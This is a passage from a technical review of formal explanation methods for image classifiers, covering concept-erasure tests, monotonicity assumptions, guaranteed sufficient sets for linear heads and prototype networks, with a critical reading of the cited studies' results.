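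Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but keep it visible. They fit a decision tree to the true yes-or-no concepts, then let a branch split further on a concept's probability only if the yes-or-no values cannot separate the remaining images. A reader can see which predictions depend on leaked information, and can estimate how much leaked at each extra split by measuring how much that split reduces uncertainty about the class.

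## Testing a set of concepts by erasing all the others

Canizales and colleagues test which concepts the head uses by removing some concepts from an image's embedding, running the head on what remains and checking whether the class changes.

The encoder computes each image's embedding once, and every test starts from that embedding. A linear map takes it into CLIP's space, an erasure procedure removes the chosen concepts there, and a second map takes the result back for the head to classify. Each test therefore takes little compute, but a vocabulary of a few hundred words allows far too many tests to run them all.

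### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Give each of the $n$ concepts in the vocabulary a switch $b_j$, which is 1 if the concept stays and 0 if the procedure erases it. Let $F(b)$ be the class that the head returns when the switches have the setting $b$, and let $k$ be the class that the classifier gave the original image. For a set of concepts $X$, Canizales and colleagues define two conditions:

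$$\text{Sufficient}(X):\quad \forall b\;\big[\,b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \in X \;\Rightarrow\; F(b) = k\,\big]$$

$$\text{Contrastive}(X):\quad \exists b\;\big[\,b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \notin X \;\text{ and }\; F(b) \neq k\,\big]$$

An *abductive explanation* is a subset-minimal sufficient set, and a *contrastive explanation* is a subset-minimal contrastive set:

$$\text{Abductive}(X) \iff \text{Sufficient}(X) \text{ and no } X' \subsetneq X \text{ is sufficient}$$

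$$\text{Contrastive explanation}(X) \iff \text{Contrastive}(X) \text{ and no } X' \subsetneq X \text{ is contrastive}$$

Here, $X$ is sufficient only if the class stays at $k$ whichever concepts outside $X$ the procedure erases, whether some or all of them. Each outside concept has either its original strength or none, whereas the stricter condition of Hoarau and colleagues allows it any value.

Checking sufficiency directly means trying every setting of the switches outside $X$, which takes $2^{n-|X|}$ tests. With 300 concepts in the vocabulary and 10 in the set, that is $2^{290}$, or about $2 \times 10^{87}$. Showing that a set is not contrastive can take $2^{|X|}$ tests. These counts are for a single candidate set, and there are $2^n$ candidate sets.

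### Monotonicity

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is *monotonic*, which means that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original class:

$$F(b) = k \;\Rightarrow\; F(b \text{ with } b_j \text{ set to } 1) = k$$

Suppose the answer is still $k$ when only the concepts in $X$ remain. Every other setting that keeps $X$ differs from this one only in having more concepts switched on. Switch them on one at a time, and by assumption the answer stays $k$ at each step, so a single test is enough to establish sufficiency. The same reasoning works backwards for contrastive sets. If erasing part of $X$ changes the class, erasing the rest of $X$ cannot change it back, so it is enough to erase all of $X$ at once:

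$$\text{Sufficient}(X) \iff F(\text{only } X \text{ stays}) = k, \qquad \text{Contrastive}(X) \iff F(\text{only } X \text{ goes}) \neq k$$

Each of these takes one erasure and one run of the head. Checking that a set is minimal also takes little compute, because we only need to test it without each concept in turn. If a much smaller subset worked, restoring all but one of the missing concepts would give a larger subset that also works.

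The assumption fails when an image contains something that supports a rival class. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "ship" and "truck", and a photograph shows a ship at a dock with a road beside it. "Water" adds 3 points to the lead of "ship" over "truck", "hull" adds 4, "road" subtracts 4, and everything outside the vocabulary subtracts 2.

| Concepts that stay | Lead of "ship" | Answer |
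|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | Truck |
| Water | 1 | Ship |
| Hull | 2 | Ship |
| Road | −6 | Truck |
| Water, hull | 5 | Ship |
| Water, road | −3 | Truck |
| Hull, road | −2 | Truck |
| Water, hull, road | 1 | Ship |

"Water" passes the single test because it yields "ship" on its own. But restoring "road" changes the answer to "truck", so "water" is not sufficient under the full definition, and neither is "hull". The only abductive explanation is "water" and "hull" together. Erasing either one alone changes the answer, so each is a contrastive explanation. But erasing "water" and "road" together leaves the answer at "ship", which also violates monotonicity.

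With a linear head like this one, monotonicity holds only if no concept favouring a rival class is strong enough to change the prediction, whichever other concepts are present. This is a strong assumption for photographs with mixed content.

### How often the assumption holds

Canizales and colleagues tested monotonicity on ten groups of images. From each group they took the 50 explanations of each kind that applied to the most images, and for each explanation they picked five images at random. They added ten random concepts to the set, one by one, and repeated the single test after each addition. Adding a concept means restoring it if the set is sufficient and erasing it if the set is contrastive. The figures are the percentages of tests in which the enlarged set still met its condition, and a dash means the group had too few images.

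| Classifier | Images | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Deer | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| ResNet18 | Cars | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| ResNet18 | Annual crops | 70.9 | 72.0 |
| VGG19 | Cats | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| VGG19 | Annual crops | 98.9 | 78.6 |
| CLIP | Horses taken for cars | – | 92.3 |
| ResNet18 | Trucks taken for another class | 65.5 | 93.9 |
| ResNet18 | Rivers taken for annual crops | 52.5 | 90.0 |
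| VGG19 | Deer taken for cars | – | 83.4 |
| VGG19 | Lakes taken for pasture | 99.1 | 79.6 |

If monotonicity held strictly, every figure would be 100%. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't, but argue that the sets remain sufficient in the great majority of cases near the tested setting. That fits the two VGG19 groups at 99%, but not the misclassified rivers, where the sets failed in almost half of the tests. Five of the eight groups are below 80%.

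The averages also cannot show how many sets satisfy the full definition, because a single bad combination makes a set fail. The averages cover only the most widely shared explanations and only one of the three erasure procedures, Ortho. Adding just a few concepts is easier to defend. Drawing settings uniformly would have restored about half of the vocabulary each time, leaving the embedding so close to the original that most tests would have passed anyway.

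The abductive explanations in the study are best read as sets of concepts that preserve the predicted class when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. It is unknown whether any given set also preserves the class when only some of the other concepts are erased.

The simplified definition works better for contrastive explanations. Canizales and colleagues prove that it picks out the same sets as the full definition, whether or not the head is monotonic. Suppose that $X$ is subset-minimal and that erasing some part of it changes the class. That part is itself a contrastive set, so it must be the whole of $X$, and erasing all of $X$ therefore changes the class. They conclude that violations of monotonicity do not harm their algorithms for contrastive explanations. The proof is correct, but it concerns only the definition, and two of the three search algorithms also rely on monotonicity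 elsewhere.

### Ortho

All the tests depend on an edit that removes some concepts and leaves the others unchanged. Concept vectors overlap, so no edit does this perfectly, and the three procedures involve different compromises.

Ortho is the procedure that Canizales and colleagues propose themselves. They look for the embedding $r$ closest to the original $z$ whose dot product with every erased concept vector is zero and whose dot product with every other concept vector is the same as before. Put the concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, and let $t$ be the list of target scores, with $t_j = 0$ for an erased concept and $t_j = c_j \cdot z$ for one that stays. The problem is then

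$$\min_r\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|r - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\top r = t,$$

and its solution has a closed form:

$$r = z - C\,G^{+}(C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C.$$

The matrix $G$ holds the dot products between all pairs of concept vectors, and $G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the concept vectors are linearly independent. If the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, erasing concept $i$ just subtracts the embedding's component along $c_i$, giving $r = z - (c_i \cdot z)\,c_i$. When the vectors are linearly independent, multiplying the general solution by $C^\top$ gives back $t$, so the kept scores don't change.

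Ortho preserves the dot product, but the strength of a concept is a cosine. The edit changes the length of the embedding, so the cosines of the kept concepts all change by the same factor. If the edit halves the length, these cosines double.

Overlap between concepts is a bigger problem. To erase "sea" while holding "ocean" fixed, the procedure must move the embedding along the difference between the two words. If their vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the edit must be about 2.3 times as long as for perpendicular vectors, and a longer edit disturbs more of what the vocabulary does not describe. If the vectors are identical, the two requirements contradict each other, and the formula would halve both scores instead of erasing one and preserving the other. Canizales and colleagues reduce the risk by dropping one word from any pair whose text embeddings have a cosine above 0.9.

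Ortho also leaves untouched the part of the embedding that is perpendicular to every concept vector. A set of concepts can therefore count as "sufficient" partly because of information that no concept in the vocabulary describes.

### SpLiCE

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, first rewrites the embedding as a sum of concept vectors with non-negative weights, using as few concepts as possible:

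$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(z,\, Cw) > 1 - \epsilon$$

Here $\|w\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Erasing a concept means setting its weight to zero and adding up the remaining terms. This changes the strengths of the other concepts but not their weights. If "sea" and "ocean" both have positive weights, removing the "sea" term also lowers the embedding's cosine with "ocean", and the remaining "ocean" term keeps some "sea" in the embedding.

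The more serious disturbance is that SpLiCE changes the embedding even when it erases nothing. It rewrites the embedding as a sum of concept vectors, but the study's vocabularies have at most 300 concepts and CLIP's embeddings have 512 numbers, so for most embeddings the sum is inexact and leaves something out. This loss alone sometimes changes the class. If SpLiCE erases the whole vocabulary, the result is a vector of zeros, whatever the image was.

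### LEACE

LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues (2023), works from examples instead of text vectors. It needs embeddings with labels for whether the concept is present, and it applies one affine map, $r = Pz + b$, to every image. The matrix $P$ changes the embeddings as little as possible on average while removing all covariance with the label:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\|Pz - z\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, c_i) = 0$$

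Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can then detect the concept. This comes closest to full erasure, but the guarantee applies to the data used to fit the map. Canizales and colleagues used 500 examples, fewer than the 512 numbers in each embedding, so the guarantee may carry over poorly to other images.

LEACE has no condition that protects the concepts that are not being erased. If boats nearly always appear with sea in the examples, then removing what covaries with "sea" also removes much of "boat". The damage grows with the number of concepts erased, since erasing each one can remove a dimension from the embeddings. Testing whether "taxi" alone is sufficient in a vocabulary of 300 concepts means erasing the other 299, which could remove more than half of the 512 dimensions. Tests of contrastive sets usually erase far fewer concepts, so they damage the embeddings less.

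### What is left after erasure

Whichever procedure edits the representation, the edit must still hold after the result is mapped back to the classifier's space. Canizales and colleagues compared two ways of mapping back, the pseudoinverse of the map into CLIP and a new map fitted on the training images. They tested both with linear detectors, trained in the classifier's space to output about 1 for images with a concept and 0 for images without it. Erasing "wheels" raised the wheel detector's output from 0.93 to 10.61 with the pseudoinverse, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.79 with the fitted map, which they chose.

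A drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is still a weak erasure. In another check, the researchers erased "horns", and the detector's reading for horns fell from 0.65 to 0.42 for ResNet18 and from 0.44 to 0.28 for VGG19. The starting values were measured after mapping the embedding to CLIP's space and back with nothing erased. Erasing "wings" instead lowered the horns reading only slightly, to 0.61 and 0.43. The edits thus mainly affected the right concept, but nearly two thirds of its reading remained. Any drop in the reading counted as a pass.

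When erasure is incomplete, part of an erased concept still reaches the head, so small sets can look sufficient when they are not. Contrastive sets tend to come out too large, because more concepts must be erased to change the class. Erasure can also damage the kept concepts, which has the opposite effect on both kinds of set, and the study offers no way to tell which effect is larger.

For VGG19, mapping the embedding to CLIP's space and back was enough to cut the reading for horns from 0.99 to 0.44, before any erasure. Canizales and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in size, since VGG19's embedding has 4,096 numbers and CLIP's space has only 512.

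### Three ways to search

Each set needs only one test, but $2^{300}$ sets are too many to try, so Canizales and colleagues use three algorithms that explore different parts of the space.

*NaiveEnum* tries sets in order of size, starting with the empty set. When a set meets the condition, the algorithm records it and skips every larger set that contains it. The researchers deliberately limited the search to short explanations of at most two concepts. For a vocabulary of 300, this means at most 45,150 non-empty sets per image.

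*XpEnum* looks for both kinds of explanation at once. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, relate the two kinds through *hitting sets*. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one member with every set in it. Abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. An abductive explanation must share a concept with every contrastive one, because otherwise one could keep all its concepts, erase the whole contrastive set, and the class would change.

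The algorithm keeps two lists, one for each kind, and repeats these steps:

1. Find a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations so far that does not contain any abductive explanation already on the list.
2. Keep only this set and run the head.
3. If the class stays the same, the set is sufficient. Drop concepts one at a time as long as it remains sufficient, and record the result as an abductive explanation.
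4. If the class changes, all the erased concepts together form a contrastive set. Shrink that set in the same way and record it as a contrastive explanation.
5. Stop when step 1 has no solution.

Suppose a ship image keeps its class if "water" and "hull" both stay, or if "crane" stays. The search begins with the empty set, which fails, and shrinking the set of erased concepts gives, for example, {hull, crane}. The next candidate, {hull}, also fails and leads to {water, crane}. The third candidate, {crane}, contains a concept from both contrastive sets, and it passes. The last candidate, {water, hull}, also passes. No candidates remain, so the search ends after four rounds, having found all four explanations.

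The shrinking step again relies on monotonicity, as the example of the ship beside the road shows. The empty set fails, so all three concepts together are contrastive. If the shrinking loop tries to drop "water", then "hull", then "road", it succeeds only with "road" and records {water, hull}. This set is not minimal, because erasing "water" alone would have changed the class. Next, {water} and {hull} each pass the single test, and the search ends. The algorithm reports two abductive explanations of one concept each and one contrastive explanation of two concepts. Under the full definitions, there are two contrastive explanations of one concept each and one abductive explanation of two concepts. The proof that contrastive explanations do not need monotonicity does not apply to this loop, because the loop never compares the set with all of its subsets. NaiveEnum avoids this error for contrastive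 sets because it tries the single concepts first.

*XpSatEnum* starts from the explanations that another search has found for a group of images. It tests each distinct explanation on every image in the group whose list lacks it. If the explanation passes, the algorithm shrinks it and adds it to that image's list. The search aims to find explanations that many images have in common, so it raises coverage by construction.

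The erasure procedure determines which searches are practical. XpEnum with Ortho or SpLiCE took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, while NaiveEnum took one and a half to two hours. XpSatEnum averaged five hours with Ortho and two with SpLiCE. LEACE has to compute a new map for every combination of concepts. NaiveEnum tests the same combinations on every image, so LEACE can store the maps and reuse them. The combinations hardly ever repeat with XpEnum, and its runs with LEACE often hit the study's 10-hour limit before finding any abductive explanation.

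### Classifiers, images and vocabulary

The study covers five classifiers. One is CLIP used without further training, where the head picks the class whose text vector has the largest cosine similarity with the image vector. For each of the other four, Canizales and colleagues fitted only the last linear layer of a trained network to a new dataset. RIVAL10 has 2,000 photographs for each of ten animals and objects, and EuroSAT has about 2,700 satellite images for each of ten kinds of land.

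| Classifier | Original training data | Dataset for the last layer | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LAION-400M | None | 150 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | RIVAL10 | 300 |
| ResNet18 | Satellite images (SSL4EO) | EuroSAT | 300 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | RIVAL10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | EuroSAT | 200 |

All the classifiers are more than 85% accurate, so groups of misclassified images usually have fewer than 100 members. The researchers drew 700 images at random from any group with more than 700. They limited XpEnum to 250 rounds per image and used its output as the starting point for XpSatEnum.

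Canizales and colleagues started with the roughly 13,000 most frequent words in COCO captions. They kept the words that also appear in a dictionary of well-defined terms, and dropped near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, which left 1,500 words. They ranked these by average strength in the dataset, ignoring the sign, and cut the list to the sizes in the table.

To choose the vocabulary size, they erased the entire vocabulary from each image and counted how often the predicted class changed. If it rarely changes, the classifier is using something that the words do not capture. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing 50 concepts changed the class in 87.5% of images with LEACE, but in fewer than half with Ortho or SpLiCE. At 150 concepts, all three procedures reached at least 75%. Reaching that level would have taken 650 concepts if the words had been ranked by how often they occur in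 captions. Vocabularies of 250 or more did best, but could make the search too slow.

### How many explanations the searches found

The number of explanations per image varies enormously. These are the averages with Ortho for four groups:

| Images | Kind | XpEnum | XpSatEnum | NaiveEnum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | Abductive | 42.5 | 547.7 | 216.2 |
| ResNet18, cars | Contrastive | 8.0 | 1,601.7 | 3.5 |
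| ResNet18, misclassified trucks | Abductive | 28.6 | 87.7 | 614.4 |
| ResNet18, misclassified trucks | Contrastive | 7.1 | 45.8 | 400.9 |
| VGG19, cats | Abductive | 62.6 | 713.6 | 167.0 |
| VGG19, cats | Contrastive | 7.1 | 336.8 | 48.1 |
| VGG19, lakes taken for pasture | Abductive | 194.9 | 10,233.8 | 3.8 |
| VGG19, lakes taken for pasture | Contrastive | 51.6 | 665.0 | 464.7 |

Misclassified lake images have more than 10,000 abductive explanations each on average, all of them subset-minimal. Subset-minimality evidently does little to narrow down the reasons for a prediction when the vocabulary has 200 overlapping words.

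SpLiCE gave shorter lists. For the cars, XpSatEnum found 91.6 abductive and 56.2 contrastive explanations per image. LEACE yielded no abductive explanations in any of the four groups because the search was limited. XpEnum ran out of time, and sets of one or two concepts were too small to preserve the class. LEACE yielded many contrastive explanations, from 258.6 per car image to 1,294.4 per lake image with NaiveEnum.

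The counts depend as much on the search limits as on the classifiers. Each round of XpEnum finds exactly one new explanation. For the lakes, the two averages add up to 246.5, so nearly all the searches must have reached the limit of 250. With LEACE, XpEnum found 9.9 or 10.0 contrastive explanations per image in 10 of the 11 groups where it found any, which also looks like the result of a cut-off.

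The results for cars are more puzzling. XpEnum stopped at about 50 explanations per image, far below 250 and well within the time limit. If it stopped because no candidates were left, the lists should be complete under monotonicity. But XpSatEnum then found another 500 abductive explanations per car, which in that case would be direct evidence that monotonicity fails on these images.

Canizales and colleagues also give a standard deviation for each average, but some of these deviations cannot be right. For cars with SpLiCE and NaiveEnum, they report an average of 0.0 abductive explanations per image, with a standard deviation of 2.8. An average over at most 700 images rounds to 0.0 only if there are at most 34 explanations in total. Even if all 34 belonged to one image, the standard deviation would be only about 1.3.

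### Images and results left out

Canizales and colleagues kept an image only if the set of all concepts in the vocabulary counted as an explanation for it under every erasure procedure they used. An image fails this requirement if its predicted class changes when nothing has been erased, which happens when SpLiCE's reconstruction or passing the embedding through CLIP's space alters it too much. It also fails if the class stays the same after the whole vocabulary is erased, because the classifier can then predict the class from information that none of the words describes.

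Those are the images on which the method explains least, and removing them raises every share computed afterwards. If an explanation applies to 60 images out of 100, its coverage is 60%, and removing 25 of the other images first raises it to 80%. The exclusions may well have been on this scale. For CLIP with 150 concepts, erasing all the concepts could fail to change the class in up to a quarter of the RIVAL10 images for any one procedure, and an image was kept only if its class changed with all three.

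With VGG19, SpLiCE's reconstruction changed the class so often that some groups had no images left. Canizales and colleagues therefore dropped SpLiCE for both VGG19 classifiers and applied the requirement with only Ortho and LEACE. This kept the other results usable, but it means that no score reflects SpLiCE's worst failure. It also makes the classifiers harder to compare, because the Ortho and LEACE results for CLIP and ResNet18 come only from images whose class stayed the same after SpLiCE's reconstruction, while the VGG19 results include images whose class changed.

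## Guaranteeing the prediction whatever the other concepts do

An erasure test shows what the head does when the concepts outside a set disappear, but not what it does when one of them grows stronger or when a concept absent from the image appears. A set can pass every erasure test and still fail in those cases, so a guarantee that covers them needs a stricter condition.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency by the values that the left-out features may take. In *baseline* sufficiency, each left-out feature gets a fixed value, such as zero. In *probabilistic* sufficiency, the values come from a chosen distribution, and the prediction must stay the same with at least a stated probability. In *robust* sufficiency, the prediction must stay the same for every value in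 a permitted range. Canizales and colleagues test baseline sufficiency when they erase everything outside a set.

In logic, a set that meets the robust condition is an *implicant*, because fixing its members implies the class. It is a *prime implicant* if none of its proper subsets is also an implicant. Prime implicants have been used to explain classifiers since at least *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines an abductive explanation as a prime implicant that is true of the case being explained. Canizales and colleagues also use "abductive explanation" for sets that pass erasure tests, which is a weaker property.

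The robust condition is hard to check in a deep network. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), checking a single set is co-NP-complete for a network with several layers, so no algorithm is likely to do it quickly in every case. Finding the smallest set is harder still, and Bassan and colleagues prove that even approximating its size is intractable. For a single linear unit, however, checking a set and finding the smallest one both take polynomial time. The methods below therefore leave the encoder out of the guarantee and apply the condition only to what comes after it.

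### The worst-case margin

OPTIMUS-Prime, which Hoarau and colleagues released in June 2026, applies the robust condition to a linear head. Each number in the embedding counts as a concept and must lie between 0 and 1.

Let $z_q$ be the activation of concept $q$, and let the head give class $k$ the score $\sum_q w_q^{(k)} z_q + b^{(k)}$. If $c$ is the predicted class, its lead over a rival $k$ is

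$$\delta^{(k)} + \sum_q z_q\,\Delta_q^{(k)}.$$

Here $\Delta_q^{(k)}$ is the weight of concept $q$ for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and $\delta^{(k)}$ is the predicted class's bias (its constant term $b$) minus the rival's.

Now hold the concepts in a set $S$ at their observed activations $z_q^*$ and let the others vary. If a left-out concept favours the predicted class, the worst it can do is fall to 0 and contribute nothing. If it favours the rival, the worst it can do is rise to 1 and contribute the whole of its negative weight. Adding up these worst cases gives the *worst-case margin*:

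$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta^{(k)} + \sum_{q \in S} z_q^*\,\Delta_q^{(k)} + \sum_{q \notin S} \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big)$$

The set $S$ guarantees class $c$ if and only if $\Gamma_k(S) > 0$ for every rival $k$. This condition is exact because the lead is a sum and each concept can vary independently within its permitted range, so all the left-out concepts can take their worst values at once.

The formula becomes easier to use when it starts from the margin with nothing held, $a_k$, and adds a *gain* for each concept in the set:

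$$\Gamma_k(S) = a_k + \sum_{q \in S} g_q^{(k)}, \qquad a_k = \delta^{(k)} + \sum_q \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big), \qquad g_q^{(k)} = z_q^*\,\Delta_q^{(k)} - \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big)$$

A gain is never negative, so holding one more concept in place cannot lower the worst-case margin. This monotonicity follows from the definition, whereas Canizales and colleagues had to assume it for their erasure tests.

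An invented classifier has two classes and four concepts. The weights $\Delta_q$ are 3, 2, −1 and 0.5, the bias $\delta$ is −1, and the activations in the image are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The predicted class leads by a margin of −1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 4.5. If no concept is held fixed, the margin is lowest when concepts 1, 2 and 4 fall to 0 and concept 3 rises to 1, which gives −1 − 1 = −2. The gains from holding each concept at its value in the image are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Concept 3 has a gain even though it is absent from the image, because holding it at 0 keeps it from lowering the margin.

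| Concepts held | Worst-case margin | Margin if the others are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All four | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The subset-minimal guaranteed sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Each loses its guarantee if any concept is removed, but {1} has one concept and the others have two, so a subset-minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

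Concept 2 is sufficient alone if the left-out concepts drop to zero. Under the stricter robust condition, it must be combined with another concept, because the margin falls to 0, a tie, at a single point of the permitted range, where concepts 1 and 4 are at 0 and concept 3 is at 1. The other concept is required even though concept 2 alone would preserve the prediction with probability 1 if the left-out activations came from a uniform distribution.

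In this image the smallest guaranteed set still has one concept, because concept 1 is strong enough alone. If concept 1 were absent, its gain would be 0 and the smallest guaranteed set would have two concepts, although {2} would still pass the zero test.

### Removing concepts and finding the smallest set

Hoarau and colleagues find a prime implicant by starting with all the concepts and removing any whose loss leaves every worst-case margin positive, until no more can be removed. One pass through the list is enough, because a concept that can't be removed from a set also can't be removed from any smaller set left after further removals. Their printed definition of a prime implicant requires only that *some* concept be indispensable, but this is a slip, since their proof establishes that every concept in the final set is.

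The result depends on the order of removal. In the example, trying to remove the concepts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 removes 1 and 3 and leaves {2, 4}. The order 1, 4, 3, 2 leaves {2, 3}, and the order 4, 3, 2, 1 leaves {1}.

With two classes, adding concepts in order of decreasing gain until the margin turns positive always gives a smallest set (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*). This works because no other set of the same size can have a larger total gain. The task resembles the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but it is easy here because every concept counts equally toward the set's size. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from the listener's opinion of four stations. The gains are 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0, and the chosen gains must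 total more than 12.26. The two largest total 12.33, so the opinions of those two stations are enough to guarantee the prediction.

With three or more classes, a concept has a separate gain against each rival, and no single ranking serves them all. Finding the smallest set then becomes an integer program, in which $s_q$ is 1 if concept $q$ is in the set and 0 otherwise:

$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^r} \sum_{q=1}^{r} s_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_k + \sum_{q=1}^{r} s_q\,g_q^{(k)} > 0 \;\text{ for every rival } k$$

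A solver can handle this exactly if a small positive tolerance replaces the zero, but Hoarau and colleagues consider that impractical when there are many concepts, so they propose two shortcuts. LowGain removes the concept with the smallest total gain over all the rivals. MaxMin removes the concept whose removal keeps the smallest margin as large as possible, which requires recomputing the margins at every step.

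Both shortcuts can miss the smallest set. Suppose there are two rivals, the margin against each is −2 when nothing is held, and five concepts have these gains:

| Concept | Gain against rival A | Gain against rival B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Q | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| R, S and T, each | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

P and Q together guarantee the prediction, with a margin of 0.1 against each rival. LowGain discards both first because their totals are the lowest, and ends with R, S and T. MaxMin discards P and then one of R, S and T, and ends with Q and the other two. Each of these three-concept sets is a prime implicant, so both shortcuts return subset-minimal explanations, as promised, but each explanation has one more concept than the set of P and Q.

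### Hundreds of concepts to tell a cat from a bird

Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on about 13,000 photographs of cats, dogs and birds. They trained a convolutional encoder that ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging over the 14 × 14 positions of the final grid gives an embedding of 512 numbers. During training, two further layers turned the embedding into a class. For the explanations, the researchers froze the encoder and replaced those layers with a single linear one.

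These are the average sizes of the prime implicants and the time each took to compute. The last row gives the results for the concepts in their original order.

| Removal rule | Concepts out of 512 | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 353.8 | 69% | 331 ms |
| LowGain | 372.0 | 73% | 6.2 ms |
| Original order | 434.4 | 85% | 5.0 ms |

Even the best rule keeps more than two thirds of the embedding to separate three classes. A careful order produces a set with about 80 fewer concepts than an arbitrary order does, so the size of a prime implicant depends on both the search and the classifier. Hoarau and colleagues don't report sizes from the integer program, so it is unclear how much smaller the smallest sets would be.

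Small problems show a similar pattern. On a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 64 input variables and ten classes, MaxMin kept 29.7 variables on average. On artificial data, also with 64 variables, it kept 46.0 with four classes and 53.9 with twelve. Each additional class is another rival to the predicted class, which adds a condition that the set of kept variables has to meet.

OPTIMUS-Prime makes its result readable by showing users a heatmap instead of a list of 350 neurons. The system computes a map of influential pixels for each concept in the set and adds the maps up, weighting each by the head's weight for the predicted class. The guarantee concerns the activations, so the prediction may still change if the highlighted pixels stay and the rest of the picture changes. As with other heatmaps, a concept that matters because it is missing from the image, like concept 3 in the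 example, may not show up. Hoarau and colleagues also noticed that several neurons often encode the same thing, so the regions for discarded concepts partly overlap with those for the concepts they kept.

### What bounded activations cost

The guarantee depends on the activations having an upper limit, which most current classifiers lack because their last hidden layer usually ends in a ReLU. If a left-out concept has a larger weight for some rival class than for the predicted class, it could then lower the margin without limit, so every guaranteed set would have to include all such concepts. If the weights were random, the predicted class would have the largest weight on about one concept in $K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, only about two concepts could be left out.

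Adding a sigmoid solves the problem but changes the network. The classifier then needs retraining, so the method is no longer purely post-hoc for most existing models. Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may be too limiting in practice. They do not report their network's accuracy with or without the sigmoid, so the size of any loss in accuracy is unknown.

They also suggest keeping the unbounded activation and estimating its range from a sample of images. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of always. The range also affects the size of the sets. If one unusual image doubles the observed maximum of a concept that favours a rival class, the most that concept can count against the prediction when left out of the set also doubles.

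A bounded range still contains combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. In the cat, dog and bird network, an average activation near 1 means the concept is strongly active at nearly all 196 positions of the grid. The worst case may combine dozens of such concepts with dozens of others that are absent everywhere. A set of concepts can therefore fail to guarantee the prediction because of an embedding that the encoder never generates.

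Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study this problem for classifiers in general. They give the example of a program that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Some pixels may be sufficient for "0" in every picture of a digit, yet fail the test because it also includes images whose remaining pixels show part of a cat. A second model that recognises unrealistic inputs would let the test ignore them. Amir and colleagues prove that explaining the classifier then becomes at least as hard as explaining the second model, which usually has to be more complex than the classifier. They also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, neural networks and decision trees can combine classifying images and recognising unrealistic inputs in one model of the same kind, but linear classifiers cannot. This suggests that OPTIMUS-Prime would lose the simple formula that makes it fast if it considered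 only a realistic range.

### One royal beak, two penguins

In prototype networks, a patch of a new image cannot be very close to two prototypes that are far apart in the embedding space, so some combinations of similarities are impossible. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (November 2025) describes a way to use this fact to guarantee predictions.

The starting point is a fault in the explanations that such networks normally display. ProtoPNet shows the user the few prototypes with the highest activations and leaves out the rest. The paper illustrates the danger with a network that has five prototypes and tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

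| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first image | Activation, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In the first image, "emperor" scores 47 and "royal" scores 115, so the network predicts "royal penguin". The top prototype is the royal beak, with an activation of 8. In the second image, the top prototype and its activation are the same, but "emperor" scores 137 and "royal" scores 115, so the network predicts "emperor penguin". A user who sees only the top prototype gets the same explanation for both predictions.

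An *abductive latent explanation* lists enough facts about the embedding to leave only one possible class. The simplest version, *top-k*, adds prototypes from the highest activation down, so every unlisted prototype must have an activation between 0 and the lowest one listed. For the first penguin, if only the royal beak is listed, the other prototypes could have activations as high as 8, and "emperor" could win by 96 points. Adding the neck patch limits the activations of the remaining three prototypes to at most 3. In the worst case, "emperor" then scores 81 and "royal" scores 95, so these two prototypes are enough to guarantee "royal".

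The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class. It belongs in the explanation because it is the second most active prototype, so none of the remaining prototypes can have a higher activation. A reader who assumes every item on the list supports the answer would misunderstand this explanation.

### Distances in place of a solver

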